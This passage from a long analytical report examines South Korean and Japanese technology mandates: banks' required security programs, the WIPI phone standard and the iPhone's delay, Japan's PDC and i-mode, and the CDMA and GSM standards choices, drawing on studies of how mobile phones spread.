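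The study also cites a much larger number, 207 million registered users, as a measure of the software's reach. That number counts internet banking registrations in 2022, not installations of the software. South Korea has about 52 million people, and someone with accounts at four banks can be counted four times.

### Why the banks kept the programs

Yun and colleagues think companies probably stayed with a familiar design because switching is costly and difficult. Each bank's web pages contain code written for particular programs, so removing or replacing a program means changing a live banking site. That work is the relevant cost, not the money already spent on the programs, which a bank cannot get back whether or not it switches. Government agencies told the researchers that many of the program makers' clients were unwilling to give up functions their websites used.

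The reluctance shows in the software companies gave their customers. The researchers compared the versions of a single program that nine banks, insurers, card companies and public services offered for download. All nine versions were different, with release dates ranging from February 2019 to August 2023. Companies that put off a routine update for years seem likely to delay a redesign too.

The makers have weak incentives too. They sell to banks, and the customers who run the software don't choose it. One maker responded to a reported flaw by blocking only the address the researchers had used in their demonstration, so real attackers could still use any other. It fixed the problem properly after the researchers complained again. This is good evidence that makers gained little from better security, but not that they pressed banks to keep the software.

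Liability may matter more, though the evidence is indirect. Customers tended to bear the losses under the certificate system, and a bank that dropped the programs might find it harder to argue in court that it had taken precautions. Testing this would require comparing how courts treated banks with and without required programs, which Yun and colleagues did not attempt.

Some evidence also points to habit. Two banks told customers they had to install the software even though the banks' own login pages worked without it, so neither technology nor law explains the demand, at least at that step. Customers may have encouraged the practice. In the survey, 44 per cent called the software somewhat or very helpful, slightly more than the 41 per cent who said they understood it, but 52 per cent said they would not have used it given a choice. The researchers left these opinions out of their main analysis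 because the wording of the questions might have influenced the answers.

Network effects, the main cause of lock-in in Arthur's model, explain little of this. A bank can drop its keyboard protection without other banks doing the same, and its customers can still send money anywhere. Each bank is held back by its own switching cost and the risk of being blamed. This kind of lock-in should be easier to escape than a shared standard, because banks can leave one at a time.

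Six banks already let customers log in without the programs, under the same law and with the same browsers as the other 11. This is the best evidence that an alternative was feasible, although the researchers tested only logins, not transfers. They also recommend replacing the special certificate software with WebAuthn, a web standard built into browsers for logging in with a digital key. The cost of converting the remaining banks is still unknown.

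For customers of the 11 banks, though, repeal had changed very little, because a private rule had replaced the public one and applied to the same kind of software.

### Reforms up to late 2026

When the issue returned to parliament on 22 October 2026, the Democratic Party lawmaker Son Myung-soo presented figures showing that 9 of 19 banks still required customers to install separate security programs, according to *Banks' Security Programs Are a Route for Hackers* (Lim Woo-seop, 2026). That is a smaller share than the 11 of 17 in the earlier study, but the two counts cover different sets of banks and may define a requirement differently, so they do not prove a decline. Lee Chan-jin, the governor of the Financial Supervisory Service, promised to discuss improvements with other agencies but announced no new rule.

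Son also disclosed 22 vulnerabilities at a recently hacked bank, on seven servers connected with IPinside, one of the programs Palant had criticised. Nobody has established that these flaws caused the breach. Several banks lost data that autumn, and Lee Do-hoon (2026), reporting for inews24, traced the leaks to systems for staff, sales support and loan agents. Shinhan Bank alone lost the details of about 25,000 people. These breaches are better evidence of neglected internal systems than of flaws in the programs on customers' computers.

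Most of the reforms since the study aim to find and repair flaws faster. Yun and colleagues asked for clear procedures for reporting vulnerabilities, and in February 2026 the government published the National AI Strategy Committee's *Roadmap for Introducing a Vulnerability Reporting, Remediation and Disclosure System* (2026). The Financial Security Institute, which serves the banks, also rewards outsiders who report flaws. The scheme covers software that financial companies use themselves or distribute to customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Launches 2026 Financial Sector Software Vulnerability Reporting Reward Program* (2026).

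In November the Financial Services Commission proposed changes to the supervisory regulation that had once required the programs. The main changes would require every financial company to list its computer systems and name someone responsible for them, and large companies to look for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once (Lee Jae-yeon, 2026, *Large Financial Firms to Check for Security Flaws Twice a Year*). The commission hopes to bring the rules into force in the first quarter of 2027. The changes would also let it order immediate checks when someone finds a serious flaw in widely used software (Do Su-hwa, 2026, *Twice-Yearly Security Checks for Large Financial Firms*). That power would be useful in an attack like those of 2023, but none of the changes would stop a bank from making customers install the programs.

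A change in liability might do more. In January 2026 the government announced a plan to widen companies' legal responsibility for breaches. Under the plan, companies are also expected to show that they took preventive measures, according to a guide by the security company AhnLab (2026). Having to pay for losses gives banks a reason to remove risky installed programs, but they may want to keep some as evidence that they took precautions.

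### The admission of AES

In one area the state kept its requirement but widened the range of technologies that satisfy it. Public bodies must protect important data with cryptographic modules (the parts of a product that carry out encryption) that the National Intelligence Service has validated. Its validation scheme accepted SEED and other Korean ciphers but long excluded the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the usual choice in most of the world. In 2024 officials said they would accept AES from 2026.

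Park Hee-beom (2026), in *Daeyoung S-Tek Cryptographic Module Passes Validation*, reported in September that a Daeyoung S-Tek module containing AES had passed validation. The company's chief executive said the scheme had only recently added the cipher. The validation came 28 years after the government produced SEED and 26 years after the United States relaxed the export rules that had prompted SEED's development.

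A product that uses AES still needs Korean validation before a public body can rely on it. Validation usually takes about a year and a half, according to *AI-based KCMVP Pre-certification System* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2026), and repeated requests for more material and tests add to the cost. Foreign suppliers that already hold certificates from other countries therefore gain less from the change than it might seem.

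The intelligence service has drafted a further change that would let public bodies storing sensitive but not secret data in the cloud use products with international AES certification instead of a Korean-validated module. The service is still consulting on the draft and plans to apply it from the second half of 2027 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). Choi Ho (2026), in *Intelligence Service Revises Cloud Security Rules*, attributes the change to trade friction with the United States and to growing demand for cloud computing from AI. Much of the pressure came from outside the system, as it did when Microsoft withdrew ActiveX.

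## Did national mobile phone standards cut South Korea and Japan off?

South Korea's government required a specific technology for mobile phones, though it never passed a law that named ActiveX. From 2005 to 2009, every phone that could use mobile data had to carry WIPI, the Wireless Internet Platform for Interoperability, a Korean standard for the software that runs downloaded games and other applications. Apple's iPhone reached South Korea only in November 2009, more than two years after its American launch, and many accounts blame WIPI for the delay.

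Japan had no such rule for phone software, but its phones became so different from those elsewhere that the Japanese compared them to the wildlife of the Galapagos Islands. Comparing the two countries is therefore a rough way to test how much a national standard can isolate a market and how much other factors do.

### The problem WIPI solved

In the early 2000s, South Korea's three mobile carriers each used a different platform for applications. According to the blog Web 2.0 Asia, SK Telecom had its own, KTF used BREW from the American chip company Qualcomm, and LG Telecom used Java. To reach all three carriers' customers, a company had to write a new game at least three times and then adjust each version to individual handsets.

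The carriers and several research institutes drew up WIPI in 2001 and 2002. It is a layer of software between a phone's operating system and its applications, so a game written once for WIPI should run on any phone that has it. Developers still ran into small incompatibilities, but according to Web 2.0 Asia, the standard had saved them a lot of time.

It is less clear that this required a law. While the government was still deciding whether to make WIPI compulsory, the carriers said they would adopt it either way, according to RCR Wireless' *Korean carriers to support WIPI platform*. They may have said so because they expected a mandate. Still, three companies can agree on a standard far more easily than millions of users can. If the carriers meant what they said, the mandate mainly affected companies outside the agreement, such as foreign phone makers.

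WIPI made applications cheaper to write, but it did not solve developers' other problems, and few people could afford to use the applications much. Changeun Cho of the University of Tokyo reports in *A Comparative Study of Information Policy in Korea and Japan after Diffusion of Smartphone* that Korean carriers kept 30 to 50 per cent of what customers paid for content, while Japanese carriers kept 9 per cent. Korean phones could open only sites their carrier had approved, and flat-rate data became a regular option in 2008, five years later than in Japan. The share of Koreans using the internet on their phones first passed 60 per cent in 2011, a level close to the 58 per cent Japan had reached in 2003.

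### The settlement with the United States

The government originally intended WIPI to be the only system for downloading content to phones. That would have shut out BREW, which already had over seven million Korean subscribers, and the US Trade Representative took up the case. Sun Microsystems, the American company behind Java, had also complained, but it withdrew its complaint in 2003 when the Koreans agreed to develop the next version of WIPI with Sun, as eWeek's *Sun Selected for Korean Next-Gen Wireless Internet Platform* reported.

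The United States and South Korea settled their dispute over WIPI, South Korea's mobile software standard, in April 2004. According to Converge Digest, the deal let South Korea require WIPI but also let carriers offer other systems, such as BREW. The mandate began in 2005, and Qualcomm (2007) announced the first phones to combine the two systems in June 2007.

The settlement protected American software that Koreans were already using. It did not help phone makers that did not want WIPI, because every data phone still had to include it. It also weakened the original case for the mandate, since carriers that kept offering BREW applications did not have to rely on a single shared platform.

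Lee and Oh (2008), in *The political economy of standards setting by newcomers*, compare WIPI with WAPI, a Chinese standard for securing wireless networks. China tried to make WAPI compulsory in 2004 but postponed it indefinitely in the same week as the Korean settlement. Lee and Oh attribute the different outcomes mainly to how open the standards were and how openly each country set them. China held to its original goal, citing national security, while South Korea conceded some of what interested parties wanted at the expense of its original aim. Compromise seems to have got WIPI adopted, but adoption alone is weak evidence of success, and the South Korean regulator abandoned the mandate in 2008.

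### Did WIPI keep the iPhone out?

WIPI was a bigger burden for foreign companies than for Korean ones because no other country used it. The engineering needed to add it cost about the same however many phones a company sold. If it cost 5 million dollars, a company selling 10 million phones in South Korea would pay 50 cents per phone, and a company selling 100,000 would pay 50 dollars. The blog post *Door Opens for Apple iPhone in Korea* (2008) reprints this argument from the lawyer Brendon Carr, who called the WIPI requirement a classic non-tariff trade barrier.

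However, foreign makers were already struggling before the rule existed. *Korea signals lifting of handset barrier* (Song, 2008) reports that Nokia, then the world's largest phone maker, entered South Korea in 2001 and left two years later because of poor sales. The mandate began two years after Nokia left.

The evidence on Apple is more direct. Kim Tong-hyung's *iPhone Pipe Dreams* (November 2008) cites a KTF official as saying that Apple, unlike Nokia and other foreign companies, had no intention of making a phone with WIPI. KTF wanted to sell the iPhone that December and was waiting for the regulator to decide. So while the WIPI rule stood, the iPhone could not be sold in South Korea unless the regulator made an exception, as it had already done for the BlackBerry.

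On 10 December 2008 the Korea Communications Commission voted to drop the WIPI requirement from 1 April 2009. The iPhone did not go on sale in South Korea until 28 November 2009, almost eight months after the requirement ended, which suggests that WIPI was not the only obstacle.

The delay is most fairly measured from July 2008, when the iPhone 3G came out in Japan, because the original 2007 iPhone worked only on GSM, the network standard that began in Europe, and neither South Korea nor Japan had a GSM network. By that measure, South Korea waited about sixteen months longer than Japan. The WIPI rule was in force for nearly nine of those months and had been repealed for the other eight or so.

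A law on location services caused part of the later delay. Any company that offered maps or directions based on a user's position needed a government permit, and the iPhone offered both. *South Korea approves sale of Apple's iPhone* (Olsen, 2009) reports that in September 2009 the commission decided to let Korean carriers obtain the permit on Apple's behalf. *South Korean regulator approves iPhone*, also by Olsen, reports that the commission gave another approval connected with location services on 18 November, but its spokesman could not immediately explain how it differed from the first.

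The carriers had their own reasons to hesitate, which Kim Tong-hyung described in June 2009 in *Will Apple's iPhone Be Successful in Korea?*. They controlled what customers could do online and charged heavily for it. The data for downloading one song cost about 5,000 won (4 dollars). The carriers made Samsung and LG remove Wi-Fi from phones sold in South Korea, because customers could have used it to go online for free. The iPhone had Wi-Fi and its own application store, and Apple usually wanted a share of the carrier's data revenue.

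WIPI may still be indirectly responsible for some of the eight months. Testing a new phone on a carrier's network could take three or four months, and neither the carrier nor the manufacturer had much reason to start while the rule barred its sale. WIPI can account for at least part of the sixteen months, and perhaps most of them. But the location law and the carriers' interests were also obstacles throughout, so repealing the rule earlier might not have brought the phone in July 2008.

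Other Korean rules limited the iPhone after it arrived. The government had to rate every game before release, and Cho notes that Apple left the games category out of its Korean store rather than submit each game for rating.

### What the delay cost

Koreans adopted the iPhone quickly. *The study on the Smartphone strategies of Samsung and LG* (Dae-Won Kim, 2010) reports that KT, which had absorbed KTF, received 53,000 advance orders, and that smartphones went from 3 to 10 per cent of the market in a week. *Tech-obsessed Koreans drive smartphone boom* (Jung, 2011) reports that South Korea had fewer than 500,000 smartphone subscribers in late 2009 and 20.1 million two years later. This suggests that many people would have bought one earlier if they could. They missed about a year of use, and Korean developers began learning to write for smartphones about a year later than they could have.

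The harm to phone makers is harder to judge. The blog Korea Information Society argues that the late move to smartphones badly hurt Korean handset exports, although sales of Korean parts for the iPhone partly offset the loss. But Samsung released its Galaxy S in June 2010, and in the third quarter of 2011 it shipped almost 28 million smartphones worldwide, compared with Apple's 17 million. Samsung had therefore recovered within two years from any setback caused by protection at home.

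LG had the same protection as Samsung but did not recover in the same way. Dae-Won Kim attributes the difference to strategy, arguing that Samsung wanted to be the best while LG wanted only to stay among the leaders. He assumed from the start that company strategy explained the shock, so his thesis is weak evidence against other causes. *The Apple iPhone Shock in Korea* (Pyungho Kim, 2011) blames "corporate and regulatory rigidity" throughout the mobile industry.

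Samsung and LG also sold phones worldwide in markets without WIPI, where they could study the iPhone from 2007. The mandate isolated Korean customers and developers much more than Korean manufacturers. In Japan, manufacturers were more isolated than customers and developers.

### Japan's separate network

Japan's isolation began with its networks. In 1992 the telecommunications ministry adopted PDC (Personal Digital Cellular), a digital mobile network standard developed by NTT, the former state telephone monopoly. Most other countries chose GSM, and a phone built for one standard cannot connect to a network that uses the other.

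Kushida (2011), in a study of why other countries so often did not follow Japan's lead in telecommunications, finds no plan to shut foreigners out. GSM needed 10 megahertz of radio spectrum for each carrier, but NTT's competitors had only 5, which was enough for PDC. The ministry had already had a trade dispute with the United States over spectrum and did not want to reopen the question. It was also not obvious at the time that mobile phones would become a mass product with a world market.

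NTT's mobile company, DoCoMo, then launched i-mode in February 1999. It let people read email, check bank balances and visit websites on an ordinary phone, when most people needed a computer to go online. Nippon.com's *NTT Docomo Ends i-Mode Mobile Service That Pioneered the Emoji* (2026) credits its success to two decisions. The first was to use a simplified form of HTML, the language of ordinary web pages, so that existing web designers could easily build i-mode sites. The second was to let customers buy content by typing a four-digit code, with the price, typically about 300 yen, added to their phone bill. DoCoMo kept 9 per cent and passed on the rest.

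The service had 5 million subscribers within a year. Its rivals copied it, and by 2009, according to Kushida, the Japanese market for mobile content was worth 15 billion dollars. DoCoMo had not needed a mandate, and Japanese customers had most of the benefits of the mobile internet years before Koreans did.

DoCoMo also took i-mode to 18 markets abroad, where it peaked around 2005 and faded. In Japan the carriers specified the phones, ordered them from manufacturers and sold them in their own shops, so DoCoMo could launch a service and the phones for it on the same day. Foreign carriers did not have this control. Nokia itself decided which services its phones would support, and few phones outside Japan could run i-mode.

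### Were standards to blame for the Galapagos phones?

Japanese makers' share of the world handset market by value fell from about 30 per cent in 1990 to under 5 per cent in 2006, and most of what remained came from sales in Japan. These figures are Kushida's, and they exclude Sony Ericsson, a joint venture with a Swedish company. Newspapers came to call the phones "Galapagos", and in *What was the Galapagos ke-tai?*, Akiike and Katsumata (2018) found that most of these articles were about technology, technical standards and features.

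The scholar Jeffrey Funk argued that differing standards made it hard for Japanese companies to succeed abroad. Marukawa (2009) explains the reasoning in *Why Japanese multinationals failed in the Chinese mobile phone market*. A Japanese company that wanted to export had to design a new phone for GSM and pay the owners of GSM patents between 6 and 10 per cent of the phone's price. The company could not spread the design cost over its sales at home, where nobody could use a GSM phone.

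Marukawa objects that Samsung and LG had the same handicap, because South Korea did not use GSM either. Yet in 2006 Samsung had 10.6 per cent of the world's GSM phone market and LG had 3.7 per cent. Chinese manufacturers had no patents to trade for lower fees, but some outsold Japanese ones in China.

But the comparison with South Korea is not quite fair. South Korea used CDMA, a standard that American carriers also used, so Samsung and LG could export phones much like the ones they sold at home and build up a foreign business before they moved into GSM phones. PDC gave Japanese makers no such opportunity. Chinese makers also had help. Their government imposed export quotas on foreign companies but not on them, and they bought many of their phones ready-made from South Korea and Taiwan.

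Marukawa also rejects two other common explanations. Japanese companies were not behind in technology, since they were the first to put colour screens, cameras and television receivers into phones. They had not neglected foreign markets either. Matsushita, which owns the Panasonic brand, opened a phone factory in China in 1995, the same year as Nokia. Marukawa concluded from interviews at 47 companies that the cause was how each country sold phones. In Japan, manufacturers built what the carriers ordered, and the carriers sold the phones with service contracts. In China, phones were sold separately and had to appeal to shoppers on their own, so skill at meeting DoCoMo's specifications was of little use.

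Kushida reaches a similar view from Japan's experience. Japanese carriers began building third-generation (3G) networks in 2001, before most of the world, and this time they used global standards. Exports did not revive, as they should have if PDC had been the main barrier. The technology crash of 2000 and 2001 delayed 3G in other countries for several years. By the time it was common there, Japanese makers were competing on electronic wallets, television reception and other features that mattered only in Japan. NEC, Panasonic and Kyocera had left most foreign markets by 2008.

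The British company Vodafone bought one of Japan's three national carriers in 2001 and replaced its Japanese-style phones with models built to global standards. It told NEC, Sanyo and Toshiba that they could supply Vodafone's customers around the world. Japanese customers thought the new phones were less capable and harder to use, and many left. Vodafone sold the business in 2006.

In Kushida's account, the way the carriers competed kept Japanese phone makers in their home market. DoCoMo kept revising the PDC standard and told its favoured suppliers early about each change, so their phones were smaller and more advanced than anyone else's. The carriers bought the phones outright and resold them far below cost, with subsidies of 300 to 400 dollars by the mid-1990s. Customers therefore hardly noticed what a phone cost to make, and manufacturers had little reason to make one cheaply. New models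 came out so quickly that no design reached the volumes Nokia and Motorola were used to.

These arrangements were hard to reform. In 2006 the ministry let customers keep their phone numbers when they changed carrier, hoping to make it easier to leave DoCoMo. The carriers responded by adding more features of their own, such as music, payments and fingerprint readers, whose data customers could not take with them. Only 3 per cent of customers switched carrier and kept their numbers in the first year.

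Kushida has the stronger case on why Japan's isolation lasted, because it continued after the standard was gone. He does less to show that the isolation would have begun without PDC. DoCoMo's influence over suppliers depended partly on its control of a standard that only it had the resources to improve, and with a GSM network those suppliers could have sold the same phones elsewhere. The standard probably helped create a way of doing business that outlasted it, much as Korean banks kept their security programs after the law stopped requiring them.

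Whether this was lock-in in the critics' sense depends on whose losses one counts. Manufacturers lost most of their foreign sales, but Japanese customers had no clearly better phone to switch to until the smartphone arrived, and they turned down the global models that Vodafone offered.

### How each country got out

South Korea ended its mandate in a single vote, even though 86 per cent of the country's phones had WIPI. The commission had considered a gradual withdrawal over six months or a year, but decided this was unnecessary because the carriers could not replace their WIPI services quickly. The repeal allowed new phones to use other platforms without requiring carriers to replace those services, and old phones continued to work.

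Leaving a national phone standard was also cheap because phones wear out or go out of fashion. A researcher at Yonsei University told Jung that South Koreans replaced theirs every nine months on average, compared with more than two years in Germany or France. At close to that pace, most phones in use would be replaced within a year or two, without anyone paying to convert them. Banks that wanted to drop ActiveX, by contrast, had to rewrite working websites.

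Japan had no rule to repeal, and its phones gradually lost to a better product. The iPhone did poorly in its first year there. SoftBank, the carrier that had bought Vodafone's business, gave the phone away with two-year contracts, but it lacked the television reception and electronic wallet that Japanese customers expected. It also lacked emoji, the small pictures that DoCoMo had introduced with i-mode, until SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, asked Apple to add them.

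Japan's move to global 3G standards had not rescued its phone exporters, but it did open the Japanese market to imports. Apple could sell the same basic phone in Japan as in Europe, so a foreign company with no interest in PDC or i-mode could compete for Japanese customers.

In both countries, a carrier trailing the market leader introduced the iPhone. SoftBank was trying to catch DoCoMo in Japan, and KT was trying to catch SK Telecom in South Korea, where SK Telecom had over half of the customers and could wait. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that somebody usually stands to profit from leading people to a better technology, as SoftBank and KT did here. But KT could not bring in the iPhone until the South Korean regulator had changed the rules.

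Japan's older system, i-mode, declined slowly. Subscriptions kept rising for two years after the iPhone arrived, peaked at about 49 million in July 2010, and fell to 3.8 million by June 2022, according to Tokyo Reporter. Japanese customers also moved to smartphones more slowly than Koreans. About 40 per cent of all Koreans were using a smartphone by October 2011, while smartphones made up 23 per cent of Japanese mobile contracts in March 2012. Cho suggests that the Japanese were slower because their old phones already gave them the mobile internet.

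DoCoMo shut down i-mode and its 3G network on 31 March 2026. According to Jiji Press's *NTT Docomo to End 3G Mobile Services at End of March* (2026), about 350,000 individual customers, many of them elderly, were still using 3G that month, as were the tobacco vending machines that check buyers' ages.

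## When has an early mandate paid off?

South Korea's biggest success with a mandated technology came in the same decade as its banking plug-ins. In 1993 the government chose CDMA (code division multiple access) as the national standard for digital mobile networks, although nobody had yet run a commercial service on it. Ten years later, wireless equipment made up 9.9 per cent of the country's exports, according to Makoto Abe, who studied its handset industry. Europe also required a single digital standard, GSM, which became the most widely used in the world. Anyone arguing against early mandates in general has to account for both cases.

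### The bet on CDMA

A mobile network has to fit many calls into a limited band of radio frequencies. Most digital designs of the time, including GSM, used TDMA (time division multiple access), in which several phones share a channel by taking turns in brief time slots. With CDMA, all the phones transmit at once over the same wide band, and the receiver picks out each call by its unique code. Nunno (2003), in *Migration to 3G Technology Standards*, a report for the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), notes that armed forces had long used the underlying technique, which resists jamming.

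The state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) first planned to use TDMA. According to ETRI's *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era*, the institute expected CDMA to carry three times as many calls as TDMA and ten times as many as analogue phones. It also worried about dependence on foreign technology, because European and North American companies had nearly finished their TDMA systems and South Korea would have been buying from them again. With CDMA, its engineers could start from almost the same point as everyone else.

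Korean companies preferred GSM, and critics in industry and the universities objected that nobody had tried CDMA in a working network. The commerce ministry wanted TDMA for the country's second mobile carrier. The communications ministry responded by moving the target for commercial CDMA up two years, to 1995. Abe dates the final decision to 1993, but ETRI puts it in May 1994, a month after its engineers made the first successful test call. If ETRI is right, the government could still have backed out until it knew the system worked.

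Qualcomm, the American company that held the key CDMA patents, was then little known. According to the trade magazine Voice&Data, Qualcomm's willingness to co-develop the system decided the matter for ETRI, which had received 55 million dollars from the communications ministry in 1989. They signed their first agreement in 1991. According to Korea IT Times' *CDMA comes into commercial use*, ETRI paid Qualcomm 17 million dollars and sent 20 employees there for a year to learn the technology.

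Qualcomm developed the phones and the radio parts of the base stations. ETRI led the work on switching, which it knew from building a digital telephone exchange in the 1980s, and designed its own equipment from Qualcomm's outline instead of waiting for detailed blueprints. Samsung, Hyundai, Maxon and the company that became LG joined the project, so several Korean manufacturers understood the technology by the time service began in 1996.

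### What South Korea gained and paid

South Korea had 3.2 million digital mobile subscribers at the end of 1996 and 26.8 million in 2000. Abe gives much of the credit to competition among the five carriers the government had licensed. SK Telecom's basic monthly charge fell from 22,000 won in 1996 to 15,000 won in 2002. Mobile phones might have spread about as fast if the five carriers had competed using GSM.

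The choice of standard mattered more for exports. When American carriers began to build CDMA networks, Motorola was slow to make phones for them, while Korean companies were already selling CDMA phones at home. Samsung formed a partnership with Sprint PCS, a young American carrier, and grew with it. The profits helped Samsung develop GSM phones and enter Europe. By 2004 Samsung was the world's third-largest handset maker and LG the fifth.

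Samsung also had strengths that did not come from the mandate. It had overtaken Motorola in the Korean market with its analogue phones, and it made its own memory chips and screens. The other two manufacturers in the project did much worse. Hyundai's handset business passed to a smaller Korean company after a financial crisis, and an American fund bought Maxon.

In return, Korean manufacturers paid Qualcomm 5.25 per cent of the factory price of each phone they sold at home and 5.75 per cent for each one they exported. On a phone with a factory price of 200 dollars, the royalty was 10.50 dollars at home and 11.50 dollars for export. Fierce Wireless' *South Korea's CDMA phone royalties reach $2.63B* reports the communications ministry's total of 2.63 billion dollars over ten years, with a peak of 566 million dollars in 2004. For comparison, Abe puts the country's handset production at 15 billion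 dollars in 2002 alone.

GSM would probably not have been cheaper, judging by the 6 to 10 per cent that Japanese companies paid for its patents. South Korea also recovered some of the money, because ETRI had negotiated a share of Qualcomm's Korean royalties. Qualcomm disputed what it owed. *Court rules Qualcomm must share Korean royalties* (Gregson, 2000) reports that arbitrators ruled for ETRI, which initially cost Qualcomm about 80 million dollars.

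The dependence on Qualcomm outlasted the second generation of phones. In 2009 Samsung agreed to pay 1.3 billion dollars plus royalties for a new 15-year licence that also covered fourth-generation technology (*Samsung to pay Qualcomm 1.3 bln dlrs in new licensing deal*, 2009). But a company that sells phones worldwide can afford such a licence more easily than one that never learned to make them. Ernst, Lee and Kwak (2014) argue in *Standards, innovation, and latecomer economic development* that countries catching up with richer ones should judge standards largely by what their companies learn, and CDMA did well by that test.

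A good result does not prove that the decision was sound when the government made it. If American carriers had all chosen TDMA, South Korea might have been left with a national standard much like Japan's PDC. Seo (2010), in *The Significance of Government's Role in Technology Standardization*, points out that the two governments' decisions looked only slightly different but had very different results abroad. But the Korean choice was more than luck. Kushida, in *Wireless Bound and Unbound*, notes that South Korea wanted a standard that would help its companies in foreign markets, while Japan at first gave those markets little thought. CDMA also had American backers, so South Korea had some reason to expect that it would not be alone in using the standard.

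### Europe's single standard and America's four

In the 1980s most European countries had their own analogue mobile systems, and a phone from one country often would not work in another. The United States had a single analogue standard, which the FCC had approved for the whole country. For the digital systems that followed, Europe settled on one standard, while the FCC let American carriers choose among four, as Gandal, Salant and Waverman describe in *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (2003).

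European telephone administrations began work on GSM in 1982. In September 1987, before the specification was complete, operators from 13 countries agreed to introduce it. The European Community also made its members reserve radio spectrum for it. By the end of 1993, GSM had more than a million users in Europe. In the United States, the FCC did not finish its first auction of spectrum for the new digital services until March 1995.

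With GSM as the single standard, Europeans could use their phones abroad, and manufacturers could make the same equipment for the whole continent. Nunno reports that the European Union had 76 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2001, compared with 44 in the United States, and that many people partly credited GSM. But Americans had also started later, and they were discouraged from getting a phone because they usually paid for calls they received as well as those they made, so the gap overstates the effect of the single standard.

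The American approach did less harm than the theory of network effects might suggest. A video recorder that uses one format cannot play tapes in another, but a CDMA customer could call a GSM customer because the carriers had connected their networks. Gandal and colleagues argue that callers care much more about reaching everyone and having a signal than about whether other people's phones use the same standard. By 2003 three of the four American standards had nearly equal national coverage. Still, customers might need a new phone to change carriers.

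Letting carriers choose also gave CDMA a market in the United States. The two main third-generation (3G) standards, CDMA2000 and WCDMA, both used coding methods derived from CDMA. Europe chose WCDMA, so its carriers benefited from a technology they had not used in the previous generation. CDMA might have survived even if the FCC had required GSM, because the Korean mandate also supported it.

The move to 3G was harder for Europe. Carriers that already used CDMA could upgrade to CDMA2000 fairly easily, but WCDMA was incompatible with the radio equipment of GSM networks. European governments and companies, together with Japan, had hoped for one 3G design on one worldwide band of spectrum. *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) describes that plan as a failure. No European operator had WCDMA running by the official deadline at the end of 2002. By January 2003, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers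 worldwide and WCDMA had 160,000.

Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's commitment to WCDMA might prove a very costly mistake. It did not, because WCDMA later became more widely used than its rival, cdma2000. The early figures had favored cdma2000 mainly because upgrading an old network was easier than building a new one.

### What comparisons across countries found

*The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (Gruber and Verboven, 2001) uses yearly data on 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. Of the 118 with analogue networks, 105 had a single standard and 13 had competing ones.

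The model assumes that mobile phones spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest when half of the potential users have one, and slowly again towards the end. If *s* is the share of potential users who have a phone in year *t*, then

log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* + *bt*

A country's *a* measures how far ahead it is, and its *b* measures how fast it is growing. Gruber and Verboven estimated how much lower *b* was in countries where standards competed.

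In Gruber and Verboven's more detailed estimates for analogue phones, the reduction is between 0.06 and 0.07, or roughly 6 to 7 per cent a year. The effect builds up, so if a country with one standard would reach 20 per cent of its potential users after ten years, a reduction of 0.065 would leave it at between 11 and 12 per cent. They concluded that a single standard sped up the spread of analogue phones considerably.

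That conclusion depends on the assumption that countries which start behind eventually catch up completely. When Gruber and Verboven instead let part of the initial gap persist in their model, the estimated effect of competing standards was close to zero (0.002, with a standard error of 0.027). The data seem to favour this version, because an estimated 78 per cent of the gap persisted.

For digital phones, the estimates also suggested slower growth under competing standards, but they were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Only 8 of the 87 countries with digital networks had more than one standard, and the data end only a few years after digital phones were introduced. There was much clearer evidence that competition between carriers sped up the spread of digital phones. Gruber and Verboven found no sign that an existing analogue network slowed that spread, which is evidence against lock-in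 at that stage.

Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, studied second-generation mobile phones in industrialised countries from 1991 to 2000. The main estimates cover the 25 countries with enough data. Countries that required one standard started service earlier, and phones then spread faster, but 120 minutes of peak-time calls cost more.

Prices may have been higher under a shared standard because carriers had less reason to compete for early customers. When networks use different standards, a customer who switches carriers needs a new phone, so carriers cut prices to win customers before their rivals do. Koski and Kretschmer could not say whether the faster spread was worth the higher prices.

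Koski and Kretschmer's result on how fast phones spread depends heavily on a statistical correction. Their data on prices and subscribers include a country only after service began there, and the countries that started early were probably those with the strongest demand. Before correcting for this, they found that a single standard had no significant effect.

The sizes of the study's estimates are also hard to believe. The price estimate, taken literally, means that a single standard made calls more than 200,000 times as expensive. This is probably because the model gives each country its own baseline, which makes it almost impossible to separate the effect of a national rule that never changed from the effects of everything else about the country. The study also assumes that a country's choice of standard is unrelated to its other circumstances. It cannot cleanly separate the effect of competing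 standards from that of charging people for incoming calls, since the United States and Canada had both. Nokia, a leading maker of GSM phones, paid for part of the research.

Together, the two studies give modest support to the view that a single standard helps a new network grow. They cannot show whether the standard later locks users in, because both datasets end before countries had to replace their digital standards.

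### The five cases compared

The table compares CDMA and GSM with the three earlier cases, ActiveX, WIPI and PDC.

| | Maturity when chosen | Use in other countries | Who could revise it | Planned successor | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveX | Working product | Wide at first, then declining | Microsoft | None in South Korea | Microsoft left it out of Edge in 2015; many sites moved to other installed programs |
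| WIPI | New | None | Korean carriers and research institutes | New versions only | The regulator ended the mandate in 2009 |
| PDC | New | None | Mainly DoCoMo | Global 3G standards | Carriers began to replace it in 2001 |
| CDMA | No commercial service yet | Wide, including the United States | Qualcomm, with American and Asian standards bodies | CDMA2000 | Carriers began to upgrade in 2000 |
| GSM | Specification unfinished | Wide | European standards institute | WCDMA | Carriers moved gradually to later generations |

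Mandates for more mature technologies did not reliably turn out better. ActiveX was the most mature of the five technologies when South Korea adopted it, and it caused problems for the longest time. CDMA and GSM were both still incomplete, so the companies that adopted them early had a chance to shape the technology and learn from it.

Use in other countries is a better guide to whether an early mandate will pay off. Makers of CDMA and GSM phones could sell much the same models abroad, and foreign companies had their own reasons to keep improving the standards. WIPI and PDC had neither advantage. Other countries also have to keep using the standard. South Korea was left with ActiveX after most of the world had moved to other browsers.

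Control over revisions matters for a similar reason. South Korea could not make Microsoft keep ActiveX up to date, and DoCoMo revised PDC in ways that favoured its chosen suppliers. More companies had a say in GSM, but their votes depended on their sales in Europe, so Qualcomm, which sold little there, had almost no influence.

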